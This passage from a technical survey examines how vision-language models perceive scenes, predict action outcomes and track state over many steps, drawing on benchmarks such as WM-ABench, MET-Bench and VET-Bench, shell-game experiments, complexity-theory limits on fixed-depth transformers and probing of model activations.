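No other plan existed because, under the rules, a covered block becomes clear only when the block on top of it moves away. If the state lists orange as not clear but lists no block on top of it, no series of moves can free it. The planner worked correctly on a state that could not exist. A simple consistency check would catch this contradiction, though it would not show which of the two answers was wrong. Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, avoid relying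 on a single reading by keeping several likely states and discarding the impossible ones.

The VLM can also make the opposite error and judge a false precondition to be true. In one household task, the goal was to have two windows open. The first, a sliding window, was already open, but its panes lined up and the VLM detected no gap, so it answered that the window was closed. The planner then instructed the robot to open it, and the simulator rejected the action. This can produce the same kind of loop as in direct planners, because the next image looks the same and the VLM is likely to repeat its answer. Giving the VLM a memory of its earlier answers made little difference on average.

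Mistakes about the effects of a move usually show up later as mistakes about a precondition. Suppose the state lists yellow as resting on blue, but yellow is really on another block. The planner will predict that blue becomes clear once yellow moves. If the VLM then correctly answers that blue isn't topmost, the program detects the conflict and reads the state again. A missing "on" fact is more dangerous, because the state may then list a block as covered but show nothing on top of it, as with the orange one. InternVL3.5 38B solved 60% of the hard tasks despite its errors on "on", which suggests that many of them were recoverable. This can't be checked directly, because Merler and colleagues did not publish accuracy separately for true and false facts.

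### Basic visual perception in 2026

Pictures of coloured blocks are easy for models, which do worse on many other pictures that people find simple. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on their 544 questions. Misreading the picture accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups were errors about a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). A language model sorted the errors by cause, and a second model from a different company attributed 72% to misreading.

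Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their test models had got wrong, and 58% of the questions include a picture, so that percentage does not estimate how often perception is to blame in everyday use. Human raters working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right on a single try across the whole set.

The models differ more when they have to be right every time. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all 16 tries for 90% of the groups in the vision category, which covers counting, colours, arrows, charts and text in images. Gemini 4 Neon scored 77% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62%. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, had scored 31%, so figures like these go out of date quickly.

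Longer reasoning did little for the most basic visual skills. Averaged over the 18 models, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised this 16-out-of-16 score by 2 points for counting objects and 2 points for reading arrows, compared with 13 for spatial questions (such as which object is in front of another or how things are stacked) and 26 for carrying out symbolic procedures. A plausible explanation is that written reasoning helps a model combine facts it has already read, but can't easily correct a detail it misread at the start.

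Other tests from the same year found larger gaps. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short visual questions that ordinary people answer reliably, found consistent weaknesses in current models. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems (11%), while three people averaged 96%. Some of its tasks involve counting the separate regions or connected shapes in an image. People count these by going over the picture piece by piece, and one missed piece makes the count wrong, so errors can add up within a single question much as they do over a ViPlan task. GPT-5.5 answered 85% of Kelly and colleagues' questions correctly, but many of those have no pictures.

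A model that scores poorly on these benchmarks may still be able to read a block scene. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 92% of ViPlan's medium Blocksworld tasks as a direct planner. In Kelly and colleagues' test, it was right on only 65% of single tries, and on the vision groups it got all 16 tries right just 5% of the time. That score is somewhat unfair to the model, because they used it to help select the questions. Even so, the contrast is a reason to test a model on the kind of picture it will receive.

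## Predicting what one action will change

A planner that has read the scene correctly still needs to know what its next action will do. ViPlan's prompts state the rules, but most scenes come without them. To predict whether a cup will move when someone slides the book it sits on, or where a ball will stop after hitting a wall, the model has to use knowledge stored in its weights. Researchers can test that knowledge by showing the model a scene, naming an action and asking for the result.

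### A benchmark that separates seeing from predicting

Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, built a large test of this kind called WM-ABench. It has more than 100,000 questions, generated with physics and driving simulators, on 23 narrow abilities. The perception stage covers space, time, motion, quantity, and visual properties such as colour and shape. The prediction stage covers what happens next:

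- Mechanistic simulation is the effect of one event or action, such as dropping an object, pushing it or turning left.
- Transitive inference is the effect of several actions in a row, which makes it a form of state tracking.
- Compositional inference is the combined effect of things that happen together, such as two balls hitting a third from different sides.

The wrong answers come from the simulator too. If the true transition is s′ = T(s, a), some wrong options show the result of a different action in the same scene, and others show the result of the same action in an altered scene. For a block pushed to the left, a wrong option might show the same block pushed to the right. All the options are simulated outcomes and look much alike, so a model can't score well by picking the most natural picture.

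Gao and colleagues ran 660 experiments on 15 models. Eleven were already a little old at the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL 72B. The other four, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the strongest models of early 2025, but they answered only 100 questions per task. All the results below are more than a year and a half old.

Qwen2-VL had the best averages among the eleven models, with 67.7% on perception and 47.5% on prediction. Its prediction accuracy varied widely. In ManiSkill, a robot simulator, it correctly answered 95.3% of questions about dropping an object and 91.4% of those about lifting one, but it was close to guessing on pushes. In Physion, another simulator, its score for dropping fell to 59.2%. Objects fall the same way in both simulators, so a model that had learned a general transition function would not lose 36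 points because the scenes differ.

Combined effects were even harder. The best of the eleven models reached 40.2% on collisions with several moving objects, where people scored 84%, and 51.3% on combined robot actions, where people scored 88%.

The models were also influenced by properties that should not matter. For instance, they tended to judge that blue objects moved faster than green ones. Gao and colleagues measured this influence by changing one property at a time and computing the average deviation of accuracy from its mean, as a percentage of the mean. If a model counted objects with 50%, 60% and 70% accuracy in three colours, the mean would be 60% and the average deviation 11% of that. When colour changed, the deviation in counting accuracy ranged from 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 17% for Qwen2.5-VL.

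### Reading the scene correctly did not fix the predictions

The models might have scored low on prediction only because they misread the scenes. To check, Gao and colleagues rescored them on three physical tasks (colliding, sliding and dropping), using only the cases in which the models had answered all the relevant perception questions correctly. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained on prediction.

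| Model | Collide | Slide | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.09 | +1.67 | +3.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 | −0.52 | +4.02 | +1.50 |
| Qwen2-VL | −0.62 | +1.36 | +1.94 |
| InternVL2.5 | +0.36 | +1.15 | +2.95 |

Small gains alone would not prove much. Let r be the share of scenes a model reads correctly, c its prediction accuracy on those, and g its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is then rc + (1 − r)g, and restricting the test to correctly read scenes gains it

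(1 − r)(c − g).

This is small if reading the scene doesn't help, but also if the model already read nearly all the scenes correctly. The relevant evidence is that c itself stays low. Earlier models scored between 47% and 60% on collisions and sliding in Physion, and four more points would still leave over a third of the answers wrong, so misreading the starting scene can't be the main cause of errors like these.

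Gao and colleagues conclude that the models lack the physical knowledge to simulate how objects interact, which goes a bit further than the evidence. The filter checks how well a model reads the starting situation, but the model must then choose among similar-looking outcomes, and the same study found that models are bad at seeing small differences. A model could therefore predict the right outcome but pick the wrong picture of it.

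The newer models did much better on some tasks. Accuracy at predicting the result of a driving action rose from 60% for GPT-4o to between 81% and 85% for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People scored 98%. On Physion's collisions and sliding, the range of scores rose to 60–79%.

### Where the models of 2026 stand

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SpaceCast-Bench*, tested 21 models on photographs of 182 real indoor scenes. The model sees the scene only before a change, reads a description of the change and answers a question about the result. In their example, a robot has to fetch an envelope from under a book with a cup on it, and should predict that sliding the book will move the cup. The correct answers come from a program that applies the change to three-dimensional scans of the rooms.

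Some of the 3,862 questions are about the scene as it is. Others are asked after the program moves, turns or removes one object, or rotates the entire layout. The table gives accuracy in percent for the best model and for the best model from Alibaba's Qwen family. People averaged 87.2% overall, and guessing would give 25.9%.

| Model | Scene unchanged | One object changed | Whole layout turned | Overall |
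|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.1 | 45.3 | 69.4 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63.8 | 43.2 | 66.6 | 55.3 |

Both models lost about 20 points when a single object changed but none when the whole room turned. This is probably because turning the room shifts every compass direction by the same angle, so the model can read the old answer off the picture and apply one correction. When one object moves, the model has to work out new relations for that object and keep all the others unchanged.

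Predicting what an action will change also requires knowing what will stay the same. When a whole room turns, whatever was to the left of a chair, from the chair's own point of view, should still be to its left, because the chair has turned too. On questions of this type, six models with special training on spatial tasks scored between 2.3% and 22.3%, while guessing would have given 31.6%. Scores below chance usually come from systematic errors, and these models probably changed answers that they should have kept. Across the benchmark, the described change alters the relation in question 2,217 times and preserves it only 277 times, so always changing the answer would do little harm on the other questions.

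The models were much better at identifying which objects move together. One task asks for the complete set of objects that would shift if a given object moved. Qwen3.7-Plus got the set exactly right 80.4% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna 74.2%, against 11.3% for guessing. So these models usually predict that the cup will move with the book, but have more trouble working out where things are afterwards. Text about cups and books can teach a model that they move together, but where they end up depends on the geometry of the particular room.

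Part of that trouble is in understanding the room itself, since even the best model got a third of the questions about the unchanged scene wrong. Li, Su and colleagues also found that explicit 3D information about the scene helped the strong general-purpose models far more reliably than generated pictures of the outcome did. This suggests that perceiving the starting state is a large part of the problem, in contrast to the WM-ABench result. But the tasks differ, and working out a room's layout from several photographs is harder than perceiving a simulated scene with a few objects in it.

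*CausalSpatial*, a benchmark that tests whether models can predict what would happen if an object in a still scene moved, such as whether it would hit something, found a similar gap. People scored 84%, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 54%. Neither benchmark included the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 38.3% on SpaceCast-Bench, is a smaller model, so its score does not represent Anthropic's best.

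### Acting and predicting on the same puzzles

In all these tests, models make predictions but never act on them. Planning benchmarks measure only actions, and comparing their scores with prediction scores is of little use because the scenes and difficulty differ. Allen (2026) avoided this problem in *Acting Without Knowing* by testing the same models on both prediction and action in the same tasks.

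The tasks are virtual physics puzzles in which the model places a tool in a scene to change what happens, sees the result, and can then revise the placement. For example, a player might drop a block on one end of a seesaw so that a ball on the other end flies into a basket. Allen's protocol scores planning (whether the placement achieves the goal), prediction (whether the model can predict the result of its own placement) and transfer (whether it can predict what new actions would do).

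The models could sometimes solve puzzles with quite different goals when they had feedback between attempts. But they often wrongly predicted the effects of their successful actions. Their predictions about their own proposals were weak and inconsistent, and their transfer to new actions was partial and less consistent than people's. How closely planning, prediction and transfer matched also varied between models, so a good planning score did not reliably indicate good prediction.

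The transfer test is the hardest to pass without a transition function. A model that has seen the block land on the seesaw could answer a question about that placement from memory, but to predict the result of a placement it has never tried, it needs a T that works for other values of a.

Feedback can also partly replace prediction. If each attempt had a 15% chance of working, ten independent attempts would solve the puzzle 80% of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰). A model that learns from its misses does better still, even if it knows very little physics. For example, if the ball flew past the basket, placing the tool a little closer to the pivot may make the ball land shorter. The model only needs to know which way to move the tool, which isn't enough to predict accurately where the ball will land.

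### What a successful action shows

A sceptic could argue from these results that success doesn't require a world model. A planner only needs a rule that takes a scene and a goal and returns one action that works. The rule doesn't have to compute T(s, a), the outcome of any given action, as a world model must. A model might have learned from millions of pictures and descriptions that balls leave seesaws when something heavy lands on the other side, and use that directly to choose where to place an object.

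*On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning* (2022) distinguished two ways for earlier machine-learning systems to solve physics puzzles. A system can go straight from the static structure of the scene to a solution, or it can predict future states first. The researchers noted that systems built to predict the dynamics usually ended up relying on the static structure because their predictions were so inaccurate. A system with a built-in world model can therefore solve puzzles mostly without using it.

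Choosing an action also works in the opposite direction from predicting its result, because it means reasoning from a wanted result back to its cause. *ENACT*, a benchmark built from first-person interaction, tests the two separately by asking models either to put future states in order given the actions or to put the actions in order given the changes. A model could do well on one task and badly on the other.

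The sceptic's argument is weakest when goals vary a lot and retries are few. Direct associations are enough for familiar puzzles, but more varied goals require more of them, and at some point learning a transition function is more efficient. This is the intuition behind the theorem that capable general agents contain world models, though models that only sometimes solve puzzles fall well short of the theorem's condition.

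### What a wrong prediction shows

Bad predictions may not show that these models lack a world model either, because answering a question about an outcome is a separate task from acting. A person can catch a ball without being able to draw its path, because they can't describe the knowledge that guides their hand. A VLM might likewise use information about outcomes to compute its action but be unable to turn that information reliably into an answer about the ball's final position. The theorem fits this view, since it recovers the world model using only the agent's choices, not its descriptions.

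Scoring can also exaggerate the gap. A puzzle usually accepts many outcomes (the ball may land anywhere in the basket), while a prediction question may accept only one. A vision-language model with an approximate world model could therefore choose good actions but still answer prediction questions incorrectly.

This objection can be tested, because any information a network uses must be somewhere in its activations. The planning tasks in *SpatialProbe* (2026) involve turning objects by their parts and fitting them into place. A rotation can go wrong because the model misreads which way a part points now, or because it doesn't represent which way the part will point afterwards. *SpatialProbe* trained a linear probe to predict the part's direction after the rotation from the activations at the last token of the model's chosen action. It compared the probe with predictions from the action's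 text alone and from the state before the action alone. The outcome depends on both, so if the network had worked it out, the probe should predict it better than either one.

The probe did not do better in any of the 18 VLMs, whether the model had chosen the rotation or had it described to it. This is stronger evidence against a hidden world model of rotations in those networks than a wrong verbal answer, because it doesn't depend on the model's ability to report anything.

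It leaves some room for the objection, though. A linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, and the network might work out the outcome at a later token than the one the researchers read. More importantly, the open models succeeded only 9.4% of the time on average on the 48 tasks that every model attempted, using the better of two control programs. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 22.9%, compared with 25.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 54.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Probing requires access to a model's activations, which OpenAI and Google don't give to outsiders. The failure to find a predicted outcome in open models that rarely succeed is therefore weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

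A model may also fail to act on a good prediction when it has one. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues gave VLM agents a separate generative world model that they could use to simulate outcomes before acting. Some agents used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents often misused the predictions they did get.

A more direct test would change a puzzle slightly, for example by shifting the seesaw's pivot, so that the picture looks nearly the same but the right action is different. A model that acts on predicted outcomes should place its tool somewhere new on the first try, while one that relies on how such scenes usually look should place it where it did before.

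## Keeping track of the state over many steps

A model can predict single moves well and still have the wrong state after four of them, because an early error carries into every later state. MET-Bench, the source of the shell-game example, measures this by giving a model the same series of changes once as text and once as pictures. Cohen and Mooney presented the current version, which covers three domains, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

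In the shell game, the prompt gives the ball's starting cup and then ten swaps. A swap is shown either as text, such as "1 swap 3", or as a picture of the three cups with two of their numbers highlighted in green. A random guess at the final cup is right a third of the time.

The chess part works the same way. The starting board and the answer are written in a text notation that lists the pieces square by square. Ten moves from real games are given either as text ("e2e4") or as pictures of a board with an arrow on it.

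In the Minecraft task, the action is always described in text, such as walking forward eight blocks, while the state is either a written description of the player's surroundings or a screenshot. The model picks the next state from four candidates. Because the model predicts only one step, the task is closer to a test of transition prediction than of state tracking.

### Recognising every swap but losing the ball

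Cohen and Mooney tested models on the shell game in four ways. In the first, the models saw single pictures and had to say which cups change places. In the second and third, they got whole games, as text or as pictures, and were asked to think step by step. In the fourth, which Cohen and Mooney call cascaded inference, the models turned each picture into text and then tracked the ball from that text. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

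| Model | Naming one pictured swap | Ten swaps as text | Ten swaps as pictures | Pictures written down first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 98.2 | 36.6 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 100 | 100 | 38.8 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 | 94.8 | 32.4 | 91.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 56.8 | 30.4 | 58.4 |

GPT-4o recognises every swap and can follow ten of them, but does no better than guessing when it has to do both at once. Cohen and Mooney conclude that these models are limited by reasoning over visual updates rather than by perception. The results only partly support this, because the perception test shows one picture at a time while the tracking test puts ten nearly identical pictures into one prompt. A model might read each picture correctly on its own but mix them up when they appear together, and describing the pictures in text first would fix that problem too.

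A score near 33% can also come from a model that reads nine swaps perfectly but has no idea about the tenth. Suppose the ball is under cup 1 and the model misses the next swap. Swapping 1 and 2 would put the ball under cup 2, swapping 1 and 3 would put it under cup 3, and swapping 2 and 3 would leave it where it is. If all three swaps are equally likely, the ball is now equally likely to be under any cup, and no later swap can restore the lost information.

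More generally, let e be the chance of misreading a swap as one of the other two, with independent errors. The chance of a correct answer after T swaps is then

P(T) = 1/3 + 2/3 · (1 − 3e/2)ᵀ.

A model that gets one swap in six wrong would be right 37% of the time after ten swaps, which is about what GPT-4o scored. With an error rate of 1%, it would be right 91% of the time after ten swaps and 65% after fifty. Accurate tracking over many steps therefore requires each step to be very reliable.

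### Chess and Minecraft

Chess scores fall more gradually, partly because Cohen and Mooney report the share of the 64 squares that the model gets right. Ten moves leave most of the board unchanged, so copying the starting position scores 74.9%. GPT-4o scored 76.0% when it answered directly from pictures, but it got only 14.1% of the changed squares right. With written reasoning, it scored 94.2% across all squares from text, 83.4% from pictures, and 92.8% when it first wrote down the moves shown in the pictures. Even from text, it got the whole board right in only 7.8% of games.

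Perception also matters more in chess than in the shell game. GPT-4o misidentified about 7% of the pictured moves, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini misidentified more than half.

In Minecraft, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic, chose the right next state 88.4% of the time from written descriptions and 41.8% of the time from screenshots. Guessing would give 25%. Larger models did better mainly with descriptions. Between the 8-billion-parameter and 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 73.0% with descriptions, but only from 28.4% to 34.2% with screenshots.

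Cohen and Mooney treat the text score as an upper bound and attribute the gap to visual understanding. But the written state includes the player's position and orientation, so predicting the result of walking eight blocks is partly arithmetic. From a screenshot, the model has to estimate distances first. A good deal of the Minecraft gap therefore comes from errors in reading the state from the image. The shell game avoids this problem by using pictures that every model can read.

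### Newer models and longer games

Models trained to reason at length before answering do much better with pictures. On ten swaps shown as pictures, Cohen and Mooney measured scores of 33% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 63% for o3 and 87% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 100%, and GPT-5.2 scored 99%. Claude 4.5 Opus also got the entire chess board right in 89% of games when the moves were shown as pictures and in 97% when they were given as text.

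Longer series of swaps are harder to track. Cohen and Mooney tested several models on up to 100 swaps described in text and up to 20 shown in pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect after 100 swaps in text, but after 20 swaps in pictures it was the only model in that test still above chance.

In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran newer models in November 2026 and extended the games. They also used videos of three identical cups in which the ball is visible only at the start. The table shows accuracy in percent.

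| Model | Way of answering | 10 pictured swaps | 50 pictured swaps | Video, 5 swaps | Video, 16 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | directly | 36.4 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | directly | 34.0 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | after reasoning | 97.6 | 40.0 | 96.0 | 34.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | after reasoning | 99.0 | 97.0 | 84.0 | 78.0 |

Without reasoning, even strong models of late 2026 were guessing. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol followed fifty pictured swaps almost without error, which by the formula above means it misread fewer than one in a thousand. Claude Opus 5.5's score on ten swaps implies an error rate of about 0.24% per swap. At that rate it would have scored 89% on fifty swaps, but it scored 40%. Either it read single swaps much less reliably in long games, or it stopped following them one by one.

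The videos come from VET-Bench, which Liu and Lee (2026) introduced in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* No single frame shows where the ball is or which cups are changing places, so a model has to compare frames. The way VLMs process images may make that difficult. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stateful Visual Encoders for Vision-Language Models* that open VLMs encode each image without access to the earlier ones, and a small change can fade before the language model compares the images.

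In March 2026, every model Liu and Lee tested scored near chance on five swaps, and most models' scores dropped sharply after just one. Gemini 3 Pro often listed the swaps and reasoned correctly from its list, but some of the swaps it listed had not happened.

Seven months later, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask About the Right Moment* that GPT-5.5 solved 94% to 96% of these videos and GPT-6.1 solved all of them. GPT-6.1 also solved 92.5% of filmed games with real cups. It solved 91.3% when the researchers mirrored the films, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Open models from eight families, including one with 397 billion parameters, scored between 22% and 40%.

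### Training on text did not help with pictures

If a model had one general mechanism for tracking a ball, training it on swaps described in text should also help it track swaps shown in pictures. Cohen and Mooney tested this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They trained it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers to the same problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. The reward was 1 for the right cup and 0 otherwise. In chess, it was the share of correct squares.

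| Training | Shell game, text | Shell game, pictures | Chess, text | Chess, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 32.8 | 45.4 | 35.9 |
| On text | 92.2 | 27.4 | 97.1 | 73.3 |
| On pictures | 39.4 | 90.4 | 67.9 | 92.5 |

In the shell game, training in one form helped only in that form. In chess, scores also rose in the other form, but no higher than the score for copying the starting board. Cohen and Mooney attribute that gain to the model learning to write boards in the correct notation.

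They suggest that the model processes text and picture updates through different pathways. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the model trained on text had never practised reading ten pictures in a row. This can't explain the failure in the opposite direction, though, because "1 swap 3" needs almost no reading. The model trained on pictures could follow ten swaps but failed when the same swaps came as text, so it can't have learned a rule for moving the ball that worked on both kinds of input.

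### Why a fixed number of layers can be too few

A transformer that answers directly has to combine all the swaps in one pass through a fixed number of layers. If each layer applied one swap, a network with 40 layers could handle at most 40 swaps.

A faster method is to combine the swaps in pairs. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, whichever cup the ball is under. A network can therefore combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then combine the results in pairs until one rearrangement is left. Ten swaps need four rounds and a thousand need ten. The number of rounds grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of swaps, but the number of layers is fixed.

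Complexity theory makes this precise with two classes of problems. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of simple two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve using more powerful gates, which can count how many of their inputs are on. In both, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length. Earlier theoretical work showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most theorists believe that NC¹ also contains problems outside TC⁰ (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹), but this is unproven.

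Liu and Lee proved that tracking k identical objects in a video is NC¹-complete for any fixed k of five or more. The problem is in NC¹, and a very simple procedure can translate every other problem in NC¹ into it. If constant-depth circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC¹, which is conjectured to be impossible.

The proof has two parts. To show that the problem is in NC¹, Liu and Lee assume that no object moves further than a distance d between frames and that any two objects are always more than 2d apart. Each object can then match only one object in the next frame, so each pair of neighbouring frames gives one rearrangement. A circuit can combine these rearrangements in pairs, as above.

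Deciding whether every object in a video ends where it began is as hard as any problem in NC¹. The proof starts from a problem known to be NC¹-complete, which asks whether a series of swaps of neighbours among five objects restores the original order. It turns each swap into a short clip in which the two objects change places, one passing above the row and the other below. A system that could decide whether every object in the resulting video ended where it began would also solve the original problem.

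If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five or more identical objects in one pass for swap sequences of every length. The theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular network fails, and it doesn't rule out success on ten swaps.

### Three cups and coloured blocks fall outside the theorem

The theorem applies only to five or more objects, and MET-Bench and VET-Bench use three. With two cups, the ball's position depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which a constant-depth circuit can work out by counting. Rearrangements of three or four objects are more complicated, but they also reduce to kinds of counting that such circuits can do. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) places the three-object problem in TC⁰ for this reason. The complexity argument therefore can't explain why GPT-4o loses the ball.

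The difficulty of tracking the state also depends on how the updates identify objects. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that tracking the state of a chess game is NC¹-complete when moves are written only as squares, as in "e2e4". Liu and Lee add that when each object looks different, a model can find an object again by its appearance instead of following it.

Blocksworld can be easy or hard in the same way, depending on whether the moves name blocks or only columns. ViPlan's moves name the block, so the yellow block is in whichever column it last moved to, and the blocks in a column are stacked in the order they arrived. A network can look up both facts without replaying the moves. If the moves named only columns, as in "move the top block of C1 to C3", which block moves would depend on all the earlier moves. Five blocks in separate columns with one spare column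 could then reproduce any series of swaps, which makes the problem as hard as the one in the theorem.

A better explanation for the failures with three cups is that the rule is hard to learn from final answers alone. Liu and Lee trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B on 500 cup videos with only the ball's final position as the target. After 60 passes through the data, the model's accuracy was still at chance. Knowing only nine of ten swaps gives no information about the final position, so a network that has learned to use nine is no more accurate than one that has learned nothing, and training has no small improvements to reinforce.

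Ye and colleagues got much better results with Qwen3.5-4B by also training the model to name the ball's position after every swap. It then solved all the five-swap videos and 91.6% of the games with ten pictured swaps, giving only the final answer. But it scored 38% on games of fifty swaps, though it had trained on games of up to thirty. It had learned to handle short games but not a rule it could repeat indefinitely.

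### How writing helps

Writing out intermediate steps gives the model more than one forward pass. To find the ball's next position, the model needs only the last position it wrote and the next swap, so each step takes the same small amount of work however long the game is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves more generally that a transformer of constant depth can use T written steps to solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve.

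In MET-Bench, written reasoning greatly helped GPT-4o track the state even when the swaps were given as text, so that perception played no part. It scored 33.0% when it answered directly and 98.2% with written reasoning. With five solved examples in the prompt but no reasoning, it scored 33.6%. Better state tracking may also be part of why written reasoning helped GPT-4.1 so much as a planner in ViPlan, where it had to work out several moves ahead.

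The steps have to be correct, however, and Gemini 3 Pro's invented swaps show that a well-reasoned text can start from wrong observations. Liu and Lee addressed this by having a model write down observations it could make accurately. Molmo2, an open VLM, can already follow an object through a video and list its coordinates every half second, but it doesn't use that skill when asked where the queen of hearts ended up. Liu and Lee fine-tuned it to write the coordinates before answering. They used 300 text examples with made-up trajectories and trained the model only on the final answer, to keep its tracking skill intact. One pass through the examples took three minutes on a single graphics card and raised the model's accuracy on VET-Bench from near chance to 91%.

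The remedy worked only on videos like these. When other researchers tested the fine-tuned model, it scored 70% on videos with sixteen swaps, 33.6% on MET-Bench's still pictures and 32.7% on the filmed games with real cups. Its errors on VET-Bench usually came from a sudden jump in the coordinates, when it mistook one identical cup for another.

Written reasoning hasn't made long tracking tasks easy for the strongest models either. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini, Claude and GPT models on text problems modelled on computer programs. The models did well when an update gave a variable a new value. When an update changed a variable based on its old value, or swapped two variables, accuracy fell steeply as the problems got longer and came close to zero on the hardest ones.

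### States in the activations

A model that doesn't write down the state might still represent it internally. The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello, in which a move can flip the colour of many pieces. In 2022, *Emergent World Representations* reported on Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves. It was never given the board, but probes could read what was on each of the 64 squares from its activations with high accuracy. Changing the activations to encode a different board also changed which moves the network predicted.

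Those probes had to be non-linear, so they may have computed part of the state themselves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Othello-GPT therefore meets even the most demanding of the three readings of "world model", which requires the network to use the encoded state. But it was trained on a single game with exact rules, so it shows what transformers can learn, not what a general-purpose VLM has learned.

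Li, Guo and Andreas later trained language models to give the order of a few objects after a series of rearrangements. They found that the networks combined neighbouring rearrangements in groups that doubled in length from layer to layer, much like the pairing method described above, and that some also used the odd-or-even shortcut. They found no sign of step-by-step simulation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested whether models such as CodeLlama 13B update a record of which object is in which box as they read. It describes their tracking as non-incremental, meaning that they gather the relevant facts once the question makes clear which box matters.

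The most direct evidence on VLMs comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained linear probes to read the ball's position after each swap. Their fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B has eight attention layers, in which a token can draw directly on any earlier token, and 24 recurrent layers, which pass information along the sequence by updating a running state. For every two additional swaps, the position first became readable about one attention layer deeper, and after about ten swaps no layers were left. If each attention layer doubled the number of swaps tracked, eight layers could in principle cover 256 swaps, so the limit of about ten comes from the solution that training found and isn't forced by the network's depth.

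Ye and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each attention layer could use its own output from earlier pictures and update a stored state with each swap. The ball's position could still be read from the network after the fourth attention layer throughout games of 100 swaps, and the model scored 99% on fifty swaps when answering in one word. When the researchers copied the stored state from one game into the middle of another, 98% of the later answers switched to match the copied game, so the model does use the state it stores. On general video questions, the change made the model better at judging the result of an action but 7.7 points worse at recalling the order of events.

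Studies of VLMs without such changes look at a single picture or a single imagined change, and often find that the models encode information their answers don't reflect. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures in which an object's height in the image was a misleading clue to its distance. A probe identified the closer of two objects from a Qwen model's activations in 99.0% of cases, but the model itself answered correctly in only 42.8%.

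*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) comes closer to planning, because it asks VLMs what a string of characters in a picture would read after a rotation that they never see. The activations moved part of the way towards those of a model looking at the rotated picture. The researchers also used the activations at each layer to score both the rotated string and the original. They concluded that the activations may contain information about the rotation, but that the answer tends to revert to the original string. This is weak evidence of a predicted state, because activations can be similar without encoding the rotated string. It does suggest that a model can partly work out the right answer about the future and still give a wrong one.

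## Finding the step that fails: perception, rules, tracking or search

To find out whether a model fails at perception, rules, tracking or search, Zhang and colleagues tested models on all four using the same Sokoban boards. They gave the models each board twice, once as a picture and once as text with the same facts.

They call the difference between the two scores the visual cost:

visual cost = accuracy from text − accuracy from image.

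Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of puzzles from text and 10% of them from pictures. Switching from text to pictures lowers its score by 20 points. Its failures on the other 70% of the puzzles in text form must have another cause, because there was no picture to misread.

Comparing picture and text scores can mislead if the text version is poorly designed. In one test, Qwen3-VL-32B correctly named the object in a marked cell 62% of the time from pictures and 28% from text, a text-minus-picture difference of −35 points. The text version marked the cell in a second grid, which the model had to line up with the board. When the researchers put brackets around the cell in the board itself, the text score rose to 86%.

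### VSP: checking a plan and finding one

*VSP* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, ICCV 2025), a benchmark, used an earlier form of this method. Most of the analysis concerns mazes and Blocks World. The mazes are grids of 3×3 to 8×8 cells with holes that the player must avoid. In Blocks World, the model sees photorealistic pictures of the starting stacks and the goal, and must name the moves that lead from one to the other. A block can always go on the table, whereas in ViPlan the columns can run out.

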